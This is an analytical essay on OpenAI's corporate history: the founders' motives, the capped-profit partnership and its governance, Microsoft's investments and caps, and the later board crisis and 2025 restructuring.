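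Musk also knew about the new company before it opened. Altman sent him the proposed terms in August 2018, and Musk's money manager, Birchall, called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". This makes it hard to argue that the founders hid the final plan from Musk, but it doesn't settle whether they were honest with him in late 2017.

OpenAI also corrected a quotation that Musk's lawyers had used to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the full call notes from September 2017, he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into "a B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a for-profit company. Musk wanted a for-profit too, with most of the shares for himself, so he can't easily claim that wanting one was a betrayal in itself.

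The longer extracts also include passages that don't help OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". Earlier in the entry, he recorded Altman telling them that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". Altman was offering them a company to keep them motivated, and he didn't mention the price of computers in the part OpenAI published. Sutskever was less attached to the idea, and said he could "be made happy in the non-profit world".

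But Brockman and Sutskever made the clearest admission openly. In "Honest Thoughts", they told Musk and Altman that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" in two or three years to drive their decisions. They had not pushed back on Musk's control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This is the best evidence on motive from either side, because they wrote it to the people they were negotiating with, it made them look bad, and there was no lawsuit at the time.

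It also counts in their favour that, after noticing that the money was affecting their judgement, they raised an objection that cost them 11% each of a company backed by one of the world's richest men. They said they would give up their equity if they had to in order to work with him. People who cared only about getting rich would probably have signed the deal.

Altman, by contrast, told Musk in August 2018 that he didn't plan to take any equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. Brockman and Sutskever had worried about a different motive in September 2017, when they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him and that his stated reasons kept changing.

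### Shares for the staff

A more respectable reason OpenAI's leaders wanted equity was that they needed it to hire people. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Ian Goodfellow was earning $165,000 a year in cash at Google and another $600,000 in stock. A charity could match the cash but had no stock to offer.

At first, new OpenAI employees could take their annual bonus of $125,000 in stock from Y Combinator or SpaceX. Altman had proposed something similar in June 2015. He saw an advantage in giving researchers rewards that were "uncorrelated to what they build", since they would then have less reason to put profit ahead of safety.

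Paying bonuses in shares could not have worked for a much larger lab. Brockman calculated that one year's bonus was worth 0.12% of Y Combinator. At that price, paying all 900 people he hoped to employ by the end of 2020 this way would have taken 108% of Y Combinator in a single year. SpaceX was much bigger, but Musk controlled those shares, and by 2018 he was trying to hire OpenAI's staff for Tesla.

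OpenAI could have paid larger cash bonuses instead, but it would have needed more donations to cover them, and the bonuses wouldn't have risen in value if the lab succeeded. The recruiting argument is therefore convincing for most of the staff, but less so for Brockman and Sutskever, who had already joined without shares in OpenAI. Sutskever had, however, given up millions at Google, and other labs would gladly have hired him.

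### If both motives were present

The founders probably wanted both money for computers and a share of the company. OpenAI's computing costs didn't depend on whether its founders wanted equity, so Musk's evidence about greed can't show that it could have managed without investors. Musk himself thought OpenAI needed billions, and he had no interest in helping Brockman get rich.

The founders' mixed motives make it harder to rely on their judgement about the alternatives. They explained at the time why they rejected Musk's company and Tesla, and those reasons hold up well whatever they hoped to earn. Their judgement about donations and public money is harder to trust. Brockman was asking donors to fund his second choice while he hoped for his first, and no published email shows OpenAI seriously pursuing government funding. Someone with nothing to gain from a company might have spent another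 year seeking money from donors and governments.

The need for computing power also doesn't fully explain the new structure. OpenAI could have sold stakes to investors without giving any to its founders. Altman, for example, led the company without one. Brockman's $30 billion stake needs a separate justification, either that he would have left without it or that he had earned it.

If donors had offered the full $10 billion in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever would probably have stayed with the nonprofit, since they preferred it to joining Tesla or starting again. They might still have lost researchers to companies that paid in stock. A charity that wanted to repeat the experiment would therefore need rich donors, founders who didn't want shares, and some way to keep staff who did.

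## How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI LP gave investors and staff a share of any future profits but left the charity in charge. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company, a term with no legal meaning. It was a limited partnership, based in Delaware according to VentureBeat, and its unusual terms were in the contracts that investors and employees signed.

Those contracts protected the charity by giving its board control of OpenAI LP from the start, whether or not the company made money. They also capped returns, though the cap would matter only if the company became extraordinarily profitable.

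### The partners and the board

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business and is liable for its debts, and limited partners, who share the profits but don't manage the business. In OpenAI LP, the limited partners were the investors and employees. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) identifies the general partner as OpenAI GP LLC, a company whose only member was the charity. The charity probably used this company as general partner to protect its own money from the partnership's debts.

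An investor could therefore put in $50 million without getting any say over who ran the lab. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk a path to absolute control, and under this structure nobody could get control by buying a larger stake.

The charity also needed control to keep its tax exemption. Aprill and colleagues cite a 2003 case about St. David's, a charity that had put all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. The appeals court wrote that if a nonprofit keeps control of such a partnership, courts presume the work mainly serves its charitable purpose. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists the steps it took with this in mind. The charity controlled the general partner, and the partnership agreement had to put charitable purposes ahead of profit. Any contract between the partnership and the charity had to be at least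 as good for the charity as a deal between unrelated parties.

The charity had eight directors in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Sue Yoon did not. (OpenAI's website now lists Shivon Zilis in place of Yoon, but TechCrunch named Yoon on the day, and so does the charity's tax return for 2019.)

OpenAI set two rules to stop these directors from profiting at the charity's expense. Only a minority of the board could have a financial stake in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including any payout. If Brockman and Sutskever were the only directors with stakes, the other six would have decided whether to pay investors.

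These rules left gaps. The announcement's only example of a conflict is payouts, so it is unclear whether directors with stakes could vote on, say, releasing a profitable but risky product. The rules also covered only financial stakes, so Altman, who had no equity, could vote on payouts even though he ran the company that needed to keep its investors happy. Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor, and OpenAI did not explain whether the foundation's stake counted as his.

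Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent", according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. The charity counted only four of its eight directors as independent in its tax return for 2020. The form doesn't treat a director as independent if the organisation or a related company pays them as an employee. Altman may have meant only that most directors had no equity, or the board may have changed by the time he testified.

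### The Charter and the purple notice

The new contracts gave legal force to OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation", meaning its main legal duty to act in someone else's interest, was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

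The limited partners' paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box, which Aprill and colleagues reproduce. The warning stated that the partnership existed to advance the charity's mission of developing safe AGI that benefits everyone, and that this duty came before any obligation to make a profit. The partnership "may never make a profit", and even in a good year the general partner could put all the cash the partnership earned back into research without owing the limited partners anything.

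The Charter also promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI added that it would be willing to merge with such a group even if investors got little or nothing. Shareholders in an ordinary company would probably sue directors who gave up the company's position for nothing. OpenAI's investors would have had a much weaker case because they had agreed to the possibility in writing.

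However, contracts can be rewritten, and Not for Private Gain points out in a follow-up that OpenAI created the company's duty to the Charter by contract, in its operating agreement. OpenAI had also left itself room to change the structure, writing in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The charity's directors had a separate duty to its purpose under charity law, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce. That duty was harder to remove, but enforcing it depended on a public official being willing to sue.

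Four years later, nearly the same notice appeared on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a related company whose members were, judging by the terms, mostly staff. Members earned a quarter of their stake after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years, as at many startups, but they needed the company's consent to sell. Anyone who left lost the whole stake unless they signed away all legal claims against the company within 60 days. The terms in 2019 may have been different.

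### What the cap allowed

Investors in OpenAI LP could receive, over the life of their investment, at most a negotiated multiple of what they put in. OpenAI set that multiple at 100 for the first round, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. The first round raised roughly $100 million, so its investors could receive at most about $10 billion in total.

It is slightly unclear whether the limit includes the return of the original investment. The formula here treats it as included, and excluding it would change the answer by only 1%.

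The table below shows how OpenAI LP would have divided different amounts between its investors and the charity. It assumes that the only investors are those in a first round of $100 million, that staff have no stakes, and that the charity gets nothing until the investors reach their cap. It also ignores tax and assumes that the board pays out all the profits.

| Total paid out | Investors receive | Multiple of their money | Charity receives | Charity's share |
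|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 0.5 | $0 | 0% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 50 | $0 | 0% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 100 | $10 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 100 | $990 billion | 99% |

On these assumptions, the charity would get nothing from a payout of $5 billion on $100 million, even though that would be an excellent return for almost any investor. It would get nearly all of a $1 trillion payout. OpenAI had something like the last row in mind when it wrote that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

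Later investors and staff had their own caps, so the charity would have waited longer to receive the excess. Suppose a second group had invested $1 billion with a cap of only 10 times its investment. It could also have received up to $10 billion, doubling the investors' combined limit to $20 billion. A lower multiple can therefore cost the charity just as much if the investment is larger.

Investors may also have had no claim on the most valuable product, AGI. Fortune (2024) explained that they could get no return from AGI if OpenAI built it, and Altman told the Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The March 2019 announcement contains no such exclusion and suggests almost the opposite, because OpenAI hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

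### How it differed from other kinds of company

OpenAI wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising money and serving the mission. These were the main alternatives:

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | Who gets the profits | What the directors must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders, without limit | Serve the company and its shareholders |
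| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, without limit | Balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose |
| Charity with a trading subsidiary | The charity | The charity | Serve the charity's purpose |
| OpenAI LP | The charity, whose board was in charge | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the charity | Put the Charter first |

A trading subsidiary is a business that a charity owns outright, such as a museum's gift shop. It can earn money for the charity, but it can't raise much from investors because all its profits belong to the charity.

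A charity can share ownership of a business with an outside company, though usually on a smaller scale than OpenAI did. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 IRS ruling about a university that set up a teacher-training business with a video company. Each owned half and appointed three directors, and the university had the final say on the curriculum. OpenAI's charity had more control than the university did, but it moved almost everything into the partnership, while the teacher-training business was a minor part of the university's work. The number of employees OpenAI's charity reported fell from 113 for 2018 to 11 for 2020.

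Brockman and Sutskever had wanted a public benefit corporation in 2017. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that the directors of such a company have to balance its purpose against other interests, but don't have to put it first. *Not for Private Gain* adds that shareholders can sue if they think the directors have neglected their interests, but the public has no such right.

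On paper, OpenAI LP was more restrictive than the company its founders had discussed with Musk, which had no published cap. This counts a little against the view that they wanted a company only to get rich, since they could have chosen a structure that gave them more.

### The first investors and the charity's assets

OpenAI named only two of its first investors, Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Khosla's $50 million could have earned it up to $5 billion. Hoffman's foundation had already been a major donor to OpenAI's charity. As a charity, the foundation would have to use any return on its investment for charitable purposes.

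It is much harder to find out what OpenAI's charity put into the company. In its 2020 return, the charity reported that it had "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP", but it didn't list them. Donated assets have to stay in the charitable sector, and according to Fortune (2024), some experts argue that a charity must receive fair market value even when it moves assets to its own for-profit subsidiary.

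The fullest account is in OpenAI's May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI wrote that the charity had transferred "certain assets" in 2019 in return for a capped stake in the company, and that an independent valuation had found the stake was worth as much as the assets. The charity also had a right to everything above the caps. OpenAI was trying to persuade the attorney general to reject a petition against it, and it didn't include the valuation or identify the assets in the letter.

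Any assets the charity transferred to the company were probably mostly software and research, since it owned very little equipment. TRT World reports that in 2016 OpenAI told the IRS it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". If the charity transferred that property in 2019, it changed its plan. Such a transfer wasn't necessarily a bad deal for the charity, but outsiders can't check without knowing what it gave up and at what price.

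The charity kept some of its assets. ProPublica shows that it held $31.0 million at the end of 2019, slightly more than a year earlier. Its liabilities fell from $23.8 million to $0.3 million that year, so the partnership may have taken over some of them as part of the deal.

The table above understates what the charity would have received, because its capped stake would have given it a share of payouts before other investors reached their caps. The charity left its percentage of the partnership blank on its 2020 tax return. But it also reported that it had no "controlled entity" as defined by a particular tax rule, and Aprill and colleagues infer from similar wording in its 2021 return that its interest was 50% or less. A 50% interest would have given the charity $2.5 billion of a $5 billion payout, and a 5% interest would have given it $250 million.

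The charity's accounts don't narrow this down. On its tax form, it answered "no" to the question of whether its investments in other organisations made up 5% or more of its assets, which were $21.4 million at the end of 2020. The stake was therefore recorded at about $1 million or less under each relevant heading. Accountants often record such a stake at what the assets originally cost, and software that a lab writes itself may not appear on its books at all, so the figure is almost no guide to the stake's real value. As late as 2024, valuation experts couldn't tell whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*.

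The 2019 transfer has no public price, but much smaller dealings between the charity and the partnership are better documented. In 2020 the partnership bought $208,690 of assets from the charity at market value. It also reimbursed the charity $3,887,133, exactly the reported cost of the facilities and employees they shared. The charity seems to have been careful about charging for offices and salaries.

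### The reaction to a cap of 100

Many people were unimpressed by the cap. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) put scare quotes around "only" when it reported that investors could earn 100 times their money. It also joked that letting some directors hold a financial interest was "partial inurement". Inurement is the legal term for a charity's earnings going to its insiders.

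The criticism was fair by the standards of ordinary businesses. A 100-fold return over ten years is 58% a year, and even a cap of 10 times would allow 26% a year. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Irpan compared a 100-fold return to investing early in "a really good startup". Investors could make more on the very best startups. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's original nine funders, put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004 and made about $1 billion, or 2,000 times his money. OpenAI's cap would have limited him to $50 million.

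OpenAI answered that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and that it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The argument about risk has some merit, because a lower cap means investors need better odds of success. If an investor will receive either the full cap or nothing, a cap of 100 times the investment lets them break even on average with a 1% chance of success, while a cap of 10 times requires a 10% chance. Investors want a profit, so they would need higher odds than these.

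As a rough guide to the odds, Irpan himself put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10% at the time. If OpenAI was certain to be the company that built it, and paid out the full cap of 100 times in 2045, the average return would be 10 times the investment over 26 years, or about 9% a year. That is close to the historical return on ordinary American shares. With a cap of 10 times, investors would on average only have got their money back. A cap of 100 times was therefore not obviously too generous for someone who thought AGI was unlikely and the only way OpenAI could make money.

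But OpenAI could also make money by selling products less advanced than AGI, and the critics had a stronger case there. With a cap of 10 and the assumptions in the table, the charity would have received $4 billion of a $5 billion payout instead of nothing, and investors would still have made ten times their money. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it chose 100 rather than, say, 30. It also told investors to treat their money almost as a donation, which is a little hard to reconcile with needing to offer them such high returns.

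Two OpenAI employees responded to the criticism the same day, but neither defended the size of the cap. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". His argument supported raising money but did not justify the particular terms. Jack Clark, the policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year.

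The same dispute came up at the trial seven years later. OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk of his earlier testimony that a capped-profit company would not have broken the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit". He had a point about how the profits would be divided, but even with no cap, OpenAI LP would have differed from an ordinary company in who controlled it and whether it had to pursue profit.

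### Later changes to the cap

Irpan also relayed a concern that nothing would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times. OpenAI had said only that it expected the multiple to fall. It negotiated each investor's cap separately, and Microsoft, which invested that July, had its own terms.

There is little public evidence of what most later investors agreed to. In August 2024, Fortune still quoted the 2019 expectation and gave no later figure. Transformer described investors' and employees' stakes in 2024 as capped at 100 times, without distinguishing between rounds. This may have been a simplification, but it leaves open whether OpenAI lowered the cap for everyone who invested after the first round.

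In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would have passed 200 times in 2028 and 1,000 times in 2037. The limit on returns from a $100 million first round would have grown from $10 billion to more than $100 billion. Investors would have moved closer to their cap only if their stakes gained more than 20% a year. Few companies manage that for long, so the charity might never have received any returns above the cap unless OpenAI grew very quickly. The schedule hardly mattered in the end, because OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

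## The Microsoft investment of July 2019

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP when the partnership was four months old. That was about 7.5 times what donors gave the charity from 2016 to 2021. In 2017, Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's request for a large amount of computing on generous terms. It agreed to invest once it could get a share of the profits and a way to catch up with Google.

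### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Microsoft (2019) said that the companies would jointly build supercomputers in its Azure cloud service, that OpenAI would move its work there, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology. In its post, OpenAI added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

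Vanian reported that Altman said in October 2019 that the $1 billion was cash, not Azure credits. But OpenAI could now rent computing only from Microsoft, so some of the cash would go back to Microsoft. Kahn (2019) pointed this out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, two days after the announcement. Neither company said how much would go back. OpenAI had spent 59% of its 2018 budget on cloud computing, and at that rate about $590 million would have returned to Microsoft. Cash was still more useful to OpenAI than credits, because OpenAI could also use it to pay salaries.

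The contracts contained more than the announcements. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Microsoft received:

- a stake in OpenAI LP with a right to as much as $20 billion of its profits;
- the exclusive right to supply cloud computing to both the company and the charity, along with the job of building a supercomputer to train their models;
- an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify.

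The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Microsoft also got an option to invest another $1 billion and approval rights over some of the company's most important decisions. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the charity's board but hadn't taken it.

OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. The ruling gives it, along with the caps for two later investments:

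| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI had said in March 2019 that it expected later investors to accept multiples below 100, and Microsoft did. The three caps add up to $92 billion, the figure in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), so the "target" in Microsoft's planning documents seems to have been the most it could receive before the yearly increases began.

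A week before the announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and added, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of the profits.

According to the ruling, OpenAI LP had to pay out a total "north of $250 billion" before the charity received the excess. The first round and Microsoft's 2019 investment account for only about $30–40 billion of that. The rest may have belonged to staff, or the figure may include later investors.

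### What Microsoft turned down in 2017 and 2018

Microsoft had wanted to work with OpenAI from the start. The day after the launch in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited the company, since Amazon "seems to have sneaked in there". By August 2016, Altman was telling Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Microsoft's internal slides, however, list the deal's benefits to Microsoft, including a prominent customer won from Amazon, a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service and access to new developers.

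In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for much more, 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, to train the Dota 2 program. Altman made a formal pitch in August and predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, replied internally that the cost ruled it out. He thought Altman's and Musk's fame would help Azure, but wrote, "I won't take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI rented the machines from Google instead.

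A second attempt to expand the deal was failing by January 2018, when a Microsoft executive told Altman he was struggling to find anyone at the company to sponsor it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough towards AGI. The executives seem to have been mainly worried that if they refused, OpenAI would go to Amazon and complain about Microsoft.

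Altman came back in March with a plan for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and related services. In an email, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email at the trial. According to GeekWire, Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was even in a position to pursue the plan, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman. His explanation is plausible, since Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, but the email refers to "donors" in the plural and fits Musk's complaint just as well.

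Scott's concern about Hoffman ended later that year at a dinner with Altman, where Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company himself and joining the charity's board. By July 2019, Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and the charity that controlled the company Microsoft was investing in. It is unclear whether he took part in either side's decision.

Altman also said at the dinner that OpenAI was raising $500 million. Its first round brought in a little over $100 million, so investors other than Microsoft were apparently less eager than he had hoped. Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI had raised only half of the $100 million it sought from donors and, if $500 million was its target for investors, an even smaller share of that. The contrast between stingy donors and generous investors is therefore weaker than it looks.

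In an email on 17 December 2018, which OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that he was negotiating for Microsoft to replace Google as OpenAI's outside supplier of computing. He didn't mention an investment and preferred to discuss fundraising in person. The talks may have begun as negotiations for another computing contract.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Google's progress in language was the main reason for the investment, judging by an email Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. Scott wrote that he had been mistaken to dismiss AI labs while they competed over "game-playing" stunts. According to *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he was alarmed that Microsoft had needed about six months to train a copy of the large version of BERT, Google's language model. Microsoft had Google's design to work from, but its own machines weren't adequate. Google had spent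 that time putting BERT into its products and moving on to bigger models. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain "why I want us to do this".

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board that month to approve the $1 billion. According to an appendix to their memo, building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked people with the right experience. Scott also wanted a customer whose heavy demands on Azure would show Microsoft what kind of infrastructure it needed to build. Google already had such a customer in its own AI labs.

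Gates disagreed. Nadella recalled in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella and Scott overruled him because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams, GeekWire reports. He said the investment could just as easily have returned nothing. He was a defendant's chief executive justifying a very large profit, but the emails from 2017 to 2019 support his account of the risk. With its return capped at 20 times its investment, Microsoft needed only a 5% chance of the full payout to break even on average, before counting any income from Azure.

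None of these reasons is philanthropic, so the investment is not evidence that Microsoft was more generous than OpenAI's donors.

### Comparing $1 billion with $133 million

OpenAI's charity had received $96.9 million by the end of 2018, and Microsoft was the first to back the lab with $1 billion. Some news coverage in 2019 would have led readers to think that donors had already supplied that much and that it wasn't enough. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019) reported that Microsoft's investment matched the $1 billion in capital OpenAI had started with, and Kahn wrote that OpenAI "felt it needed more money" even with an endowment of that size.

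The correct ratio, 7.5 to 1, compares what OpenAI raised by selling rights to its future with what it had raised in gifts. It doesn't measure how much more willing companies are than donors to support AI research. OpenAI's donors gave up their money for good and got at most a tax deduction. Microsoft bought a claim on future profits, a customer that could not go elsewhere, a licence and a say in major decisions. If OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's investment could cost it $20 billion, whereas a donation of the same size would have cost it nothing.

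Microsoft and the other backers wanted a return and were unwilling to give away billions of dollars, as Fortune (2025) explained. Microsoft's refusals in 2017 and 2018 are fairly good evidence for this. It would not lose money on discounted computing in exchange for publicity, but it invested $1 billion when it could share in the profits.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's new structure, because Google released BERT and OpenAI released GPT-2 between the refusals and the investment. By 2019 Microsoft badly wanted OpenAI's expertise, so it might have offered a much larger discount than in 2017 even if OpenAI had still been only a charity.

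The investment also gave OpenAI computing power that donations could not. Within six months the companies had built their first supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. The charity could have afforded to rent the machines for that one training run, but somebody had to build them first, and in 2017 Microsoft had declined to supply computing on that scale to a customer it had no stake in.

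### The first product

In March 2019 OpenAI had said that it would focus on developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products". When it announced Microsoft's investment, Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license its technology and let Microsoft sell it.

In June 2020, 15 months after the March 2019 announcement, OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface that let other companies' software use GPT-3 for a fee. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that by 2020 it had to show that its technology "could generate revenue before reaching AGI" to raise more capital, "so we built our first product".

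OpenAI was probably not short of cash at the time. A billion dollars would have lasted 19 years at the charity's 2018 rate of spending, and even a lab growing very fast would have struggled to spend it in one year. OpenAI said it built the product for the benefit of whoever would provide the next investment. Karpathy had warned about this kind of distraction in early 2018.

Selling access to a model isn't necessarily a distraction. OpenAI says it learned from the product how much safety in the real world differs from what it had expected in the lab. A charity could also have sold the same product to pay for its research. The pressure also came from how much capital OpenAI wanted, and there is no evidence that Microsoft demanded a product in 2019.

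The link to Microsoft is much clearer from 2021. In February of that year, while negotiating the second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep receiving Microsoft's investments.

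### From one donor to one company

Musk objected in September 2020, after Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was not a neutral critic, having tried to put OpenAI under his own control, but notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives that October mention a similar idea, that "we are effectively owning" OpenAI.

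By one measure, OpenAI had become more dependent on a single funder. Musk had supplied about 65% of the charity's cash by late 2017. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money in OpenAI LP, which implies that the other limited partners had put in about $176 million. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft's stake was "not majority", which can be consistent with the memo because staff and the charity had stakes without putting in cash. OpenAI had also given up the freedom to change cloud suppliers, which it had used between 2016 and 2018 to move from Amazon to Microsoft to Google in search of better terms.

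OpenAI answered that the charity's board still controlled the company. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and one of its executives, Michael Wetter, testified that it had "zero voting rights". Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and wouldn't do so if that was contrary to the mission. The licence excluded AGI. If OpenAI's board declared that the lab had built it, Microsoft would lose access to future models.

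This reply is right about who ran the lab from day to day, but Microsoft's approval rights weaken it. Changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution were among the "Major Decisions" that required the consent of limited partners holding a majority of the contributed money, so Microsoft could block them by itself. Unless the agreement made an exception, Microsoft could have stopped the kind of merger with a safety-conscious rival that OpenAI had said in March 2019 it would accept.

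Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That may show restraint on Microsoft's part, but OpenAI would also have had little reason to ask for something it expected Microsoft to refuse.

The AGI exclusion protected the charity against a distant possibility. Microsoft could still earn money from everything OpenAI built before AGI, which was all that either company could sell in 2019. If the board had invoked the exclusion by declaring AGI while the lab still needed money, it would have antagonised OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider.

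Microsoft was still a safer backer than Musk in some ways. Unlike him, it had a contract that required it to provide its money, and it depended on OpenAI in return. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". In April 2022, as he prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it.

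## What became of the nonprofit's control and the donors' purpose

In 2019 OpenAI promised that the charity would stay in control of the new company and receive all profit above the investors' caps, for the public's benefit. By 2022 the company depended on Microsoft for money and computers, though the charity still formally controlled it. The charity, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, still appoints the company's directors, but its other powers are now much narrower. It gave up the surplus profit in exchange for about a quarter of the company's shares. Musk sued over what had happened to the charity and lost because he had waited too long, so no court has decided whether OpenAI misused its donors' gifts.

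### The charity after 2019 and the firing of Altman

The charity's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. A charity can control a business without employing the people who work in it, so this didn't break the promise of control. But the directors then had hardly any staff of their own, so they had to learn about the company mostly from the executives they were supposed to supervise.

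The nonprofit's directors used their power over the company on 17 November 2023, when four of the six, including Sutskever, fired Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, Sutskever among them, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman got his job back within days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

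The contracts worked as written, since no investor had a vote that could stop the directors. But the directors couldn't make the staff stay. Many employees held stakes in the company, which OpenAI had offered to attract staff, and had been about to sell some of them at a valuation of about $86 billion. This gave them a reason to resist the board. The board also explained itself badly, and a better-prepared one might have done better. Still, the charity couldn't remove a chief executive whom both the staff and the largest investor wanted to keep. The episode is weaker evidence about whether the charity could control smaller decisions, such as delaying a product.

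### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the charity would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the amounts it now needed. Under this plan the charity would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder.

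On 5 May 2025, OpenAI reversed its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, gives much of the credit for the final terms to nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Musk may also have contributed. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets, which the board rejected. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a takeover. Such rights protect the charity, but also protect managers from hostile shareholders.

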